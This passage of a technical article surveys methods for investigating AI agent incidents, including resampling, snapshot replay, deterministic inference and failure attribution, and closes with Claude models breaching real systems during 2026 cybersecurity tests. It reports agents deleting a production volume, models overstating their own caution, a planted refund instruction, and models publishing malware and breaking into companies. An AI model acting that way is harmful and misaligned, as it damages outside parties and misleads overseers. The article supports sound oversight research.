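The researchers then replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations produced gains 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points higher than the substitutes did, even when the substitute came from a stronger model. This is the best evidence here that an untrained model's explanation contains information that another model's doesn't. Some of the advantage may come from reasoning that only the original model could see, but the Gemma 3 models also showed it, and they don't write out any reasoning. The advantage is real but small, and most of the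 benefit came from having a sensible explanation, whichever model wrote it.

Between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that every predicting model got the answer wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men when swerving would have killed four women, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. With the sexes swapped, it swerved into the men, although a reader who trusted the stated principle would have predicted that it would let the car continue.

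People seem to gain less from a model's explanations than models do. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 volunteers predicted how GPT-4 would answer variations of yes-or-no questions. With GPT-4's explanations, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The explanations helped most when they stated a criterion that also applied to the new question. Sometimes a persuasive but irrelevant detail led people to change a right prediction to a wrong one.

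For an incident report, the increase in confidence is worrying enough to outweigh the small gain in accuracy. An engineer who reads a fluent account may feel they understand the agent and skip the re-run that would have shown they were wrong.

### Treating "I would have stopped" as a hypothesis

The agent's sentence about the deleted volume is best treated as a hypothesis about the model. It is easy to obtain and may well be right, but the fact that the agent wrote it is only weak evidence that it is true. Other models can suggest hypotheses too. Karvonen and colleagues gave two Claude models descriptions of four puzzling behaviours that other researchers had already explained. For every behaviour, the published explanation was among each model's first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts. An investigator can therefore give the log to a different model, ask for several possible causes,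 and test those alongside the agent's own explanation.

Agreement between the models shouldn't count as independent confirmation. If the agent and three other models all write that a "production" label would have stopped it, they may simply share an idea of how a careful assistant behaves. Blandfort and Pawar found this kind of agreement when every model said it would never use the forbidden tools, although many of them did use them.

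It helps to ask the agent how often a capable AI agent would delete the volume after reading the label, as well as what it would have done itself, because the general question invites less self-flattery. If an agent predicts a 0% chance of deletion for itself and 15% for agents in general, the second figure is probably the better starting guess for both. Developers can train models to report their failures more honestly, but that won't help with a tendency the model can't detect.

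In the invented case, the agent stops in only 90% of runs when the label reads "production", so "I would have stopped" is too strong. The claim also leaves out what the agent would have done if the label had read "test". Until someone tests the claim, the account should mark it as a guess and say how to test it: "I expect I would have stopped on reading 'production', but I have not tested this. Resampling my next action with that label in the context would show how often I stop."

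## Restoring the situation before the action

Resampling stops once the model has chosen an action. To find out what would have happened next, an investigator has to execute the action in some environment. A replay does this by restoring the situation before a step and running the agent forward from there. If the restored situation differs from the original in a way that matters, the replay's results apply to a different incident.

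The situation includes the outside world, meaning the files, databases and services that the agent's tools can reach. It also includes the running process, which is whatever the programs hold in memory, such as open connections or their place in a stream of random numbers. The last part is the context, which is what the agent reads. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) groups the world and the process as the "executable state" and treats the context separately, because an experimenter can change the context without changing anything else.

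A rollback has to restore the files and the running process to the same point. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes how restoring only the files leaves the program holding the contents of files that no longer exist, while restoring only the process leaves the program working from old memory on files that have since changed.

The undo features in agent products restore much less than a replay needs. Claude Code can rewind files, the conversation or both. But according to Anthropic's documentation, it doesn't track files changed by shell commands and usually doesn't restore edits made by subagents (helper agents). Google's *Rewind sessions for agents* says the company's agent toolkit restores the state of one session and leaves external systems to the developer. Neither feature would bring back a storage volume that an agent had deleted with a command.

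### Three ways to go back

| Method | How it works | Where it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Load a snapshot | Put back a saved copy of the files and, ideally, the memory | It omits whatever nobody saved |
| Re-execute the recorded steps | Start from a clean system and run the logged commands again, without the model | Commands may give new results, and live services carry them out twice |
| Use recorded or simulated results | Run the model, but answer its tool calls from the log or a stand-in | The log has no answer to a new call, and a stand-in may give a wrong one |

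A snapshot has to exist before the action, so the operator must already have been saving snapshots. Saving and restoring them has become fast. DeltaBox saves files and memory together and rolls back in an average of 1.86 milliseconds. *TimeTravelContainer* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) copies a whole running system, including its processes and internal network, and cuts the time to clone a chip-design session from 86.5 seconds to about one second. For some agents, saving only the files is enough. *TenonAgent* (2026) sets out the conditions: every action runs as a fresh process that ends before the next one starts, nothing keeps running in the background, and everything that has to last is in designated folders.

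Even a complete memory snapshot contains only one end of a network connection. *Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (2021) points out that the internet protocols TCP and TLS assume a single client with a single identity, so restored copies have to reconnect. Copies also share random-number state, so they may produce the same supposedly unique identifiers. AWS therefore tells developers to generate fresh random values after starting a machine from a snapshot. Linux reseeds its own generator after a clone, but Chalios (2022) noted in *#snapsafe* that other generators stay identical. Fresh random values are right for a live service, but an exact replay has to reuse the original ones.

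Without a snapshot, an investigator may still be able to re-execute the steps from a complete log, but this is slower. In Dong and colleagues' tests, copying the files back and re-executing took 14.2 seconds per restore, about half of it spent repeating earlier actions. In *SecondChance*, Dokme, Avsian and Heck (2026) collected 129 situations in which an agent had just made a mistake, and kept only those they could restore exactly by replaying the recorded run. Their software also checks each fresh copy before a model acts in it.

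That verification matters because the same command can have a different result the second time, for example if it installs a package that has since changed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp criticise an earlier study on these grounds. Its researchers rebuilt 590 situations by re-executing recorded code, and confirmed only that the code was the same each time by comparing hashes, short fingerprints that change if the underlying data changes. They didn't hash the resulting state, so nobody knows whether the rebuilt situations matched the originals.

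The biggest danger is that a restored agent may repeat actions on live services. Many services prevent accidental repeats by giving each request a reference number and ignoring a second request with the same number. But a restored agent rewrites its request, often with a new number, so the service treats it as new. In *ACRFence*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) restored an agent to the point before a payment in ten trials with a simulated bank, and the bank paid twice in all ten. It never paid twice in ten trials without a restore. They also found reports of repeated or leftover side effects in all 12 agent frameworks they surveyed. An investigator should therefore remove every working credential for a live service before starting a replay.

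Using recorded results avoids this risk. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) uses stand-in tools throughout and excludes real tools with side effects. But recorded results cover only what the agent originally did, and the purpose of a counterfactual is to have it do something new. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp re-ran a commercially hosted model on customer-service tasks, 52 of 56 calls had already left the recorded path. The log of the deleted volume has no result for reading the label, so the investigator has to supply one, and should run the replay once with "production" and once with "test".

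None of these methods reverses effects outside the restored system. Dong and colleagues state that their rollback does not undo changes on other machines, and that undoing a remote database write needs help from the service that holds the database. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) similarly states that restoring a local file does not prove that the disclosure of a secret has been undone. If an agent emailed a customer list to a stranger, a replay with a stand-in mail server could test whether the agent would send it again, but not what the stranger would have done with the list.

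Restoring a situation in the laboratory does not mean that the real damage was reversible. Dokme and colleagues could reset all 129 of their situations, but in 15 of them the environment's code proved that no action available to the agent could have corrected the mistake.

### Why the same input can give a different answer

A hosted model may choose a different action even when its context is restored exactly and its temperature is 0, the setting at which it always picks the most probable token. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) explains how rounding and server load produce different answers. These two factors probably caused the varying results that Rabanser and colleagues saw.

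Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order of an addition can change its result:

(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1

In the first line of arithmetic, the 0.1 is lost to rounding because the number it is added to is so large. A model does a huge number of additions to produce each token. To save time, the server processes many users' requests in a batch, and the batch's size affects how it groups the additions. Other people's requests can therefore change the rounding in yours. This is usually harmless, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different word.

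The variation comes from the changing batch. Thinking Machines Lab found that a popular explanation, that parallel processors finish in an unpredictable order, was mostly wrong, because repeating one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip gave identical results every time.

The lab asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 matched for the first 102 tokens. Feynman's birthplace then appeared as "Queens, New York" in 992 answers and "New York City" in 8. When the lab made the server add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, this fix increased the running time from 26 seconds to 42.

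SGLang and vLLM, two widely used programs for serving models, soon adopted the approach. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of 34% and added a seed for each request, so that runs above temperature 0 could repeat too. *LLM-42* (2026) found that a single request needing repeatable output could cut the speed of its whole batch by 56%, and suggested that this was why people mostly used the feature for debugging. *CoRun* (2026) reported losses of up to 74% and proposed padding batches to a constant shape instead. Fixing the arithmetic is not enough by itself. *Vosti* (2026) explains that the software that schedules requests and stores earlier results can change the inputs to the arithmetic.

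By November 2026 most of the speed penalty for repeatable output had gone. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that serving programs also choose between calculation routines according to the batch. With SGLang's standard settings, changing only the load changed the answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems. The paper's system fixes those choices in advance and takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as normal serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the existing repeatable modes. It guarantees repeatable output only while the hardware, software version and settings stay the same.

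An operator who wants an exact replay needs to have switched on such a mode before the incident. Switching it on afterwards would make the re-runs match each other, but the original run's rounding depended on other customers' requests, which probably nobody kept. Customers of a commercial model usually can't switch it on. Pakhomov and Nijkamp re-sent three requests to a hosted model with the same text and seed. They could compare four pairs of replies, and none matched. On a server they controlled, all 34 calls matched. The hosted test was very small, and an intermediary may have discarded the seed.

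### Copies that agree with each other and are all wrong

Pakhomov and Nijkamp's main experiment used AgentCE-Bench, a test environment whose tools can be set to fail at random. They took snapshots in 24 states, restored them, and compared what happened next with the original live run. A fixed set of rules, rather than a language model, chose each action and retried failed calls, so any difference had to come from the restoration.

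| Comparison | States that differed when 5% of calls failed | States that differed when 20% failed |
|---|---|---|
| Restored snapshot and live run | 9 of 24 | 20 of 24 |
| Five restored copies with one another | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| State rebuilt by re-executing the steps, and live run | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Snapshot plus random-stream position, and live run | 0 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

Every restored snapshot had the same hash as the original, but the snapshots did not include the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Programs usually take random numbers in order from a fixed sequence determined by a starting value, called the seed. The live run had already used part of the sequence. The restored copies had the right seed but started from the beginning. Re-executing the steps avoided the problem because it used the same numbers along the way.

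This could mislead an investigator in the case of the deleted volume. Suppose the delete tool's label lookup fails when the next random number is below 0.25, which happens a quarter of the time, and the sequence begins 0.62, 0.11, 0.85, 0.07. Earlier tool calls had used three numbers, so in the incident the tool drew 0.07, the lookup failed, and no warning appeared. The investigator now restores five copies with the label set to "production". Each draws the first number, 0.62, so the lookup works and all five print a warning. Since the log contains no warning, the investigator wrongly concludes that the real label read "test".

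Comparing the copies with one another can't reveal that a field is missing from the snapshot, because they all start from the same wrong position. The hash can't reveal it either, because it covers only the saved data. It caught all 45 of the single-field changes that Pakhomov and Nijkamp made to that data. When they ran the copies without a seed, the copies disagreed in 17 and 22 of the 24 states, which would have been a clear warning. Setting a seed is normally good practice, but here it hid the fault by removing that disagreement.

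The final grade didn't show that the runs had failed at different points either. The rules retried each failed call until it worked, so every run reached the same graded result. Anyone comparing only the results would have reported a perfect restoration. That would be a serious mistake after an incident, when a failed lookup may be part of what needs explaining.

The experiment originally used one seed for all the states, which gave differences in 18 and 24 of them. After seeing those results, Pakhomov and Nijkamp added separate seeds and the comparison among seeded copies, and they later made the separate-seed figures their main ones. This made the main figures smaller, which lessens the usual concern about changing a plan midway. A more important limit is that the experiment did not use a language model, so it does not show how often such differences would change an agent's choices.

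Another failure occurred without an error in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps. Copying the saved database files back had no effect because the running program kept using a version in memory. Only a check of the restored data exposed the problem.

### What evidence of fidelity should contain

Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that replays come with a "replay certificate", a measured rate of agreement between restored runs and a separate reference run, with nothing edited in either. The reference can be the live run or one rebuilt by re-executing the steps. They distinguish two standards of agreement, and which one to use depends on the claim being made.

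**Exact agreement** means that the restored run repeats the reference run step by step when both use the same random numbers. It is necessary for claims about one particular run, such as "with the same random numbers, the added line of advice would have prevented this deletion."

**Agreement in distribution** means that many restored runs produce each result at the same rate as many reference runs, within a margin set beforehand. This is enough to support a claim about frequencies, such as "with the added line, the agent would delete the volume in about 30% of runs." It is usually the only achievable standard for hosted models.

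The weaker standard is still hard to check after an incident, because the live run happened only once. If 100 unchanged re-runs never delete the volume, the deletion may have been a rare event or the restoration may be faulty, and one live run isn't enough to tell which. An operator can avoid this problem by testing the restoration method in advance on rehearsal systems, where they can repeat the live run too.

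Starting two alternatives from the same restored copy makes the comparison between them fair, but it doesn't connect either to the incident. Only the comparison with the original run does that. To let readers judge it, a replay should report:

- what the restoration included and what it is known to omit
- which reference run the investigator used
- which steps and results the investigator compared, beyond the final outcome
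- how many restorations the investigator attempted, counting those that failed, and how many agreed
- the rate or margin that the investigator set beforehand as good enough
- whether the comparison caught a difference planted on purpose

Pakhomov and Nijkamp want this evidence behind any claim that something in an agent's history caused it to act as it did. They show how a count from transcripts can mislead. In one safety benchmark, responses from outside services delivered the harmful instructions in 84.9% of successful attacks, but they also did so in 84.6% of all classifiable tasks, so the first figure doesn't show that such responses are especially dangerous.

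The standard is still a proposal, and neither of their own measurements applies it. None of the earlier replay methods they examined came with a measured rate. Shah's software calculates how often replayed actions match, but the paper gives no figure. The full certificate is necessary when the claim is about what happened to the data, but it would be excessive for resampling, where an investigator can compare the rebuilt input with the logged one.

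### Changing the history in a damaged world

Replays often start too late. Suppose an agent deleted a production volume without checking its label, and an investigator wants to know what would have happened if it had checked. The only snapshot dates from after the deletion. The investigator edits the transcript so that the agent reads "production" and leaves the volume alone, then resumes the run from that snapshot. But the volume is still gone, so the agent's next command to it fails, and the agent starts investigating a disappearance that nothing in its transcript explains.

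This replay shows how the agent acts on the new transcript when the volume is already missing. Pakhomov and Nijkamp call this a controlled direct effect, the effect of what the agent reads while the world stays as it is. It leaves out everything the check would have changed in the world, including whether the service kept its data. The agent could hardly have met the new transcript and a missing volume together in practice, so its behaviour in this replay may be a poor guide to anything else.

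The state of the world can by itself make a large difference to how well an agent performs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite *ChainSWE*, a test in which coding agents fix a series of bugs in the same program. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when the researchers reset the program to a correct version before each one, but 36.5% when they had to continue from their own earlier work. Correcting only the transcript would have left the faulty code in place.

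Sometimes an investigator needs to change only the transcript. If the agent later told the user that it had removed a leftover test copy, the investigator might ask whether it was repeating its own earlier guess. The investigator could test this by deleting the guess from the transcript and leaving the volume deleted, and the edited transcript would still match the state of the storage system. But to learn what checking the label would have saved, the investigator has to start before the deletion, with the volume in place, or change the transcript and the storage system together.

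## Re-running the agent with a different action

With the volume back in place and the context as it stood just before the deletion, an investigator can try each alternative and see what happens. The procedure has five steps:

1. Restore the storage system, the running programs and the agent's context to the decision point.
2. Carry out a different action in place of the original one, and add its result to the context.
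3. Let the same agent continue by itself, with the same model and settings, until it finishes or runs out of steps.
4. Repeat this many times and count how often the harm occurs.
5. Run the agent equally often from the same point with nothing altered, and compare the counts.

The investigator should decide what counts as harm, and how many runs to make, before seeing any results.

Suppose the operator of the deleted volume has an accurate snapshot from just before the deletion. On the restored system, the volume is labeled "test" even though the live service is using it, so the label was stale. The investigator makes 20 runs of each kind.

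| What happens at the decision point | Runs that lose the data | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|---|
| The agent decides again, with nothing altered | 17 of 20 | 0.64 to 0.95 |
| The agent checks the label first | 18 of 20 | 0.70 to 0.97 |
| The agent copies the volume to separate storage first | 0 of 20 | 0 to 0.16 |

Checking the label did not help. The agent read "test" every time, and in 18 of the 20 runs it then deleted the volume. Twenty runs are too few to rule out a small benefit, since the true difference could be anywhere from 17 percentage points fewer losses to 27 more. But the agent had written that production would not have been affected if it had checked, and in this incident production very probably would have been affected anyway.

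Copying the volume cut the rate of data loss by 85 percentage points, with an interval of 58 to 95. None of the 20 runs with copying lost data, but copies may still fail occasionally. If one copy in fifty failed, there would still be no losses in 20 runs about two times in three. The service also went down whenever the agent deleted the original after copying it, so copying would have looked much less useful if the investigator had counted outages instead of lost data.

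The company may still want its agents to check labels, since most are accurate. Correcting the stale ones would make the checks more useful.

### What to compare the new action with

In three of the 20 unaltered runs, the agent left the volume alone and kept the data. An investigator who made no unaltered runs could easily mistake a chance success like this for the effect of a change. If ten changes have no effect and the investigator tries each one once, there is about an 80% chance that at least one will seem to save the data (1 − 0.85¹⁰). CausalFlow treats a step as responsible if at least one replacement makes the run succeed, so it is open to this error if it tries each replacement only once.

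Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, faced the same problem with ordinary chatbot conversations. They took 237 conversations that had gone badly, replaced one of the model's earlier replies at a time with "Acknowledged", and replayed the user's messages. At least one replacement improved the final answer in 63.7% of the conversations, though most replacements changed nothing. Because trying several positions in each conversation makes an improvement by chance more likely, they also replayed some conversations without any edit. Editing helped more than regenerating the replies did.

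In the "unaltered" runs in the table above, the agent chose again at the decision point. The investigator could instead repeat the original deletion and let only the later steps vary. All 20 unaltered runs would then lose the data, because the agent cannot recover it afterwards. Compared with those runs, the label check would appear to save the data in two runs out of 20.

Repeating the deletion is the right baseline for estimating the probability that a check would have saved the data in this incident, which is about 0.1. Letting the agent choose again shows whether requiring a check works better than running the agent again without requiring one. The second comparison matters more for prevention, because a future agent will make a fresh choice.

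### Why reading the transcript is a weak substitute

Asking a model to identify the step that caused a failure from the transcript takes fewer resources than re-running the agent, but early results were poor. Who&When, a 2025 collection of failed runs by teams of agents, labels the step at which each run went wrong. According to Shah, the best method identified the labelled step only about 14% of the time. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) reports that accuracy has since reached 28% on the hand-crafted part of the collection and 52% on the part with automatically generated agent teams.

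*Who&When Pro*, a 2026 successor, has labels that are harder to dispute. It replayed successful runs exactly up to some step and then injected an error, producing 12,326 failed runs in which the faulty step is known. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and o3 on 311 of these runs, all by an agent that plays text games. The models found the faulty step in 56% to 59% of them.

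Xu and Gao got better results from a much simpler program, a classifier that scores each step by its words alone, without comparing it with any other step. It found the error in all 311 runs and 95% of the errors in runs by a second agent. Injecting the errors had evidently left traces in the text. In the text-game runs, the agent's written reasoning nearly always stopped at the faulty step, so a rule that picked the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time.

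Models that Xu and Gao trained on these labels scored at least 99.7%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when the researchers added reasoning after the error. The untrained models lost at most 9 points, so they had mostly not relied on this clue. Real incidents don't contain such traces. On 55 failures from a different collection, which agents had made without any injected error, GPT-4.1 found the labelled turn in 54.5% of cases and a similar word-based classifier found it in 20%.

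A method can also guess the right label from position alone. Naagarajan and Streif found that a rule that always names the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time on three sets of runs by customer-service agents. ReplayRCA, a benchmark from October 2026, cites this range as if it held for existing benchmarks generally, but the same rule was right only 12% of the time on the hand-crafted part of Who&When. The rule did well on the three sets because most of those agents had given up, and by convention the label for such a failure is the step where the agent gives up, usually the last one. In the larger set of 596 failures that Naagarajan and Streif checked by replay, only 66 contained a step that made the goal unreachable. When they scored only failures with such a step, the rule did little better than chance.

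### Comparing labels with restarts

All of those scores measure agreement with a label, and a label can be wrong about the cause. In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) checked labels against measurements. They restarted a coding agent from many points in each of 47 failed runs and used the task's own tests to measure how often it succeeded from each point. If the agent succeeds in 40% of restarts from just before a step and 10% from just after it, that step lowered its chance of success by 30 percentage points.

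Four frontier models then read the runs and marked the first mistake in each. Only 7 of their 188 answers named the step with the largest drop. This understates how well the models did, because the largest drop is hard to locate. In simulated repeats, the researchers' full procedure found exactly the right step only 28% of the time.

Measuring the agent's chance of success before and after each marked step avoids this problem. Shen and colleagues did this for 95 marked steps, with at least 16 restarts on each side. They found a drop of 20 points or more at 4 steps and no drop at 64. With so few restarts, they could have missed a small drop, but they would usually have detected a step that doomed the run. A person with a software-engineering background marked some of the same runs and also did poorly. The researchers measured 10 of the steps this person marked and found no drop at 5.

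The agent usually went wrong early, while it was still reading. The largest drop in its chance of success came a median of 28% of the way through the run, and in 81% of these steps the agent only read something. In one run, a file search at step 6 led the agent to the wrong part of the program. It succeeded in 9 of 32 restarts from before that search and in none of 32 from after it. The models that judged the transcripts tended to mark later steps, where the wrong idea became visible as a faulty edit or a failing test. They also marked mistakes that weren't decisive, and the two newest models did so in 8 of 10 successful runs.

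In 30 of the 47 runs, no single step accounted for half or more of the loss, so there is no good answer to which step caused the failure, however well the model reads.

Wrong labels can also lead to bad decisions. Shen and colleagues calculated what would happen if an operator abandoned a run at some step and restarted the task with the remaining budget. Restarting at steps chosen using the measurements raised expected success from 44% to 57%, while restarting at the steps the models had marked lowered it by 3 to 8 percentage points. They then made 240 real restarts at the steps chosen using the measurements, and 39% succeeded, compared with an estimated 26% if the agent had carried on.

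The command that deleted the volume is easy to find in the log, but the step at which the agent decided the volume was a leftover may have come much earlier and looked harmless. Finding that step by brute force would take many continuations. Shen and colleagues needed an average of 331 per failed run.

### Finding the last decision that could have helped

Shah's Causal Agent Replay, released in June 2026, is software that looks for the responsible step by experiment. It offers five kinds of change at a chosen step:

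| Change | For the deleted volume |
|---|---|
| Redraw the action from the same context | Let the agent decide again whether to delete |
| Force a particular action | Have it inspect the label |
| Replace a tool's result | Show it a label that reads "production" |
| Edit the history | Add a line advising care with storage volumes |
| Swap the model from that step on | Let a different model finish the task |

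The software finds the responsible step only by resampling actions. It keeps the recorded actions before a step, samples a new action at that step, and runs the agent forward many times. If the harm occurs less often, a different decision at that step could have helped.

But the agent also chooses every later action afresh, so redrawing an early step that played no part in the incident can seem to help, as it did in Mahale's four-step run. Shah gives the example of a support agent that receives a message with a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. If a fresh decision leads to a refund only 40% of the time, redrawing the decision cuts refunds from 100% to 40%. Redrawing the harmless lookup has the same effect, because the agent then has to make the decision again. Redrawing the refund command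 or the confirmation changes nothing, because the agent has already decided to issue the refund.

Shah's rule is to pick the latest step at which redrawing has an effect whose confidence interval excludes zero. Here that step is the decision rather than the lookup. The rule finds the agent's last chance to avoid the harm, which may come well after the original mistake. The chosen step can also change with the number of runs, because more runs can reveal a small effect at a later step.

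Redrawing one step at a time gives misleading results when two steps cause harm only together. Suppose an agent turns off the backups at one step and deletes the volume at a later one, and that it would repeat each mistake with probability 0.3 if it chose again. The chance of losing the data is then:

- 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 if it chooses again at both steps
- 0.3 if it keeps one mistake and chooses again at the other step
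- 1 if it keeps both mistakes

How much the deletion adds depends on what happens to the backups. It raises the risk by 0.21 (from 0.09 to 0.3) if the agent chooses again about the backups, and by 0.70 (from 0.3 to 1) if the backups stay off. Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide a joint result by averaging what each part adds over every order in which the parts could be put together. With two steps there are two orders, so the deletion's share is:

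(0.21 + 0.70) / 2 = 0.455

Turning off the backups gets the same share as the deletion, and together they account for the whole increase of 0.91. Redrawing one step at a time would attribute 0.91 to the backups and 0.70 to the deletion, which adds up to 1.61.

Shah tested the software on a simulated run with this structure and the same total of 0.91. The software estimated shares of 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about zero for a third step that had no influence. An engineer can't tell from nearly equal shares which step to fix. The number of combinations doubles with each extra step, so for long runs the software samples some of the possible orders and gives an interval for each share.

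Both methods have passed tests only on small synthetic models in which Shah had planted the cause. The tests show that the calculations recover a known cause, but not how well the software would do on a real incident with dozens of steps and a cause nobody knows.

### Other methods that use re-runs

Causal Agent Replay is one of several recent methods that re-run agents. AgenTracer uses re-runs to produce training data, while DoVer, REFLECT, CausalFlow and SymTrace use them to test causes or repairs. Pakhomov and Nijkamp compare several of these methods, as does *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026).

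| Method | What it changes | What the re-run is for |
|---|---|---|
| AgenTracer | Replaces actions with correct ones, and plants errors | Labelling runs to train a model that names the faulty step |
| DoVer | Edits a plan or message at a saved step | Testing a suspected cause |
| REFLECT | Adds a repair message to the recorded conversation | Testing a suspected step |
| CausalFlow | Replaces a step, and predicts the rest of the run where it can't execute it | Finding a small repair that makes the run succeed |
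| SymTrace | Rebuilds the run from its log up to a chosen point, then regenerates the rest | Separating real repairs from lucky re-runs |

AgenTracer trained a small model on data from re-runs, and it beat Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on Who&When by up to 18.18%, so such data can make a model better at reading transcripts. SymTrace found that plain re-runs, with no guidance, repaired 6.9% of the failures in its own collection, well below the 15% of unaltered runs that kept the data in the invented case. The rate depends on the agent and the task, so an investigator has to measure it for each incident.

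### Scoring a diagnosis by whether it works

ReplayRCA uses re-runs to score the diagnosis itself. Small models worked as agents in the back office of a simulated online shop, where they handled refunds, product recalls and damaged stock. Canale and Soulis gave each failed run to 13 other models or model versions, told them that it had failed but not why, and asked for one step and one replacement action. The diagnosing model could not send the agent any advice. The software restored the shop to the chosen step, carried out the new action, and let the original agent continue five times. It also ran five continuations from the same step with the agent's original action. The score is:

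repair = (successes with the new action − successes with the original action) / 5

Canale and Soulis express it in percentage points. They kept only stable failures, in which the agent failed at least two of three fresh attempts and rarely succeeded when the software repeated one of the agent's own actions. That left 62 runs, averaging 66 steps each.

Grok 4.7 had the highest score, +51.3 points, with a 95% interval of 40 to 63. Claude Haiku 5.5 had the lowest, +32.3. None of the differences between models was significant after correction for the 78 possible comparisons, so the scores don't support a ranking. Scores also depended heavily on settings. With more room to reason, Claude Haiku 5.5 rose to +47.4. Five of the failures were not repaired by any model, and some of these may have needed more than one correction.

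In one run, the agent sent a customer an incomplete email. Nine of the models rewrote the email, and with each rewrite the agent succeeded in four or five of five continuations, compared with one of five when it sent the original. Gemini 3.8 Flash instead changed the amount of a refund one step earlier. The agent never succeeded after that change, and only the comparison with its original refund, which led to success in three of five continuations, showed that the change had made matters worse.

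Two results are relevant to checks like reading a label. Replacement actions that made the agent read something it had skipped scored +41.1 on average, compared with +46.5 for actions that redid the faulty operation directly. The comparison is rough because the two groups covered different failures, but it suggests that adding a missing check often helps when the information is correct. Always correcting the last step worked poorly. GPT-6.1 Sol scored +45.2 when it could choose which step to correct and +28.1 when it had to correct the last one.

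A diagnosing model can get a high repair score without finding where the trouble began. Suppose an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. The diagnosing model can make the agent read the policy or correct the refund. Both repairs may succeed, but only the first identifies why the agent made the mistake. Another limitation is that the results come from a single simulated business, and one small model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, produced 41 of the 62 failures.

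Canale and Soulis also tested whether models could prevent the same failures. Five models supervised runs as they happened, without knowing which would fail. Before each irreversible action, the supervisor could let it proceed or replace it, with at most one replacement per run. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the better models at diagnosing finished runs but the weakest of the five supervisors. On the 62 failing runs, its score fell from +45.2 when diagnosing to +30.6 when supervising, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002). The three other models that did both jobs showed no clear difference between them.

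GPT-6.1 Sol's interventions came early, and 81% of them made the agent read something, compared with 41% to 48% for the other supervisors. After reading it, the agent still had to make the later decision itself and could repeat its mistake. A label check has the same weakness, because the agent decides what to do with the result. So an agent that writes a good account of an incident may still be a poor choice to guard against the next one.

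### Agents that diagnose their own runs

ReplayRCA does not test whether an agent can diagnose its own failures. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna both worked as agents and diagnosed runs, and together they produced 21 of the 62 failures, but Canale and Soulis give no separate scores for these. The sample would be too small anyway, since they estimate that detecting a 10-point difference between two models takes about 84 failures. A fair test would give each model its own failed runs and a similar number of other models' failed runs, then compare the repair scores. Blandfort and Pawar found that models predicted their own behaviour no better than that of others, which gives little reason to expect that models would diagnose their own failures better.

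Some training methods already depend on self-diagnosis. *My FAULT* (2026) uses a diagnosis of the agent's run to divide a penalty among its steps. In one simulated household task, the agent had to put a hot tomato on a side table. It tried three times to heat the tomato, without effect, and later assumed the tomato was hot. It then examined the tomato, found it cold, and heated it properly. About 89% of the penalty fell on the three failed attempts, but another 10% fell on the examination, which had let the agent recover. If training often penalized useful checks like this one, it could teach an agent to check less.

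In *Beyond Skill Evolution* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), the model that had carried out the tasks also read the records of its runs, looking for cases where the surrounding software had dropped or buried information it needed. When the cause was unclear from the record, the model tested its guess by resampling one decision with and without an edit to the context.

The researchers then used the diagnoses that had enough support to change how the software managed context. With a DeepSeek model, scores on held-out tasks rose by 3 to 5 points on all three benchmarks. The gains suggest that a model can learn from its own failures when it can test its guesses, but they don't show that each diagnosis was correct or that a different model would have done worse with the same records.

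## Self-reports tested in the Claude cybersecurity incidents of 2026

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had to decide how much to trust its models' accounts of a series of break-ins. Its initial explanation relied mostly on what the models had written while they worked. Six weeks later, after resampling the models from the incident transcripts, Anthropic withdrew part of that explanation.

The first explanation appeared on 30 July in Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which followed a review of 141,006 test runs. In each incident a Claude model was working on a capture-the-flag exercise, in which it has to break into a fictional company's computers and find a hidden piece of text. The prompt told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet open. Three models reached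 real systems:

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a public registry of Python software. The package ran on 15 outside systems, and the model used credentials that leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model lost its assigned target, looked for others, and broke into an unrelated company's systems.
- Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for the fictional one, which had nearly the same name, and took data from it.

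Anthropic wrote that the models believed these systems were part of the exercise, and that this belief was arguably reasonable. It judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Some details in the same report don't fit this account well. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided it was in a simulation, partly because the systems it reached gave the year as 2026, which was correct.

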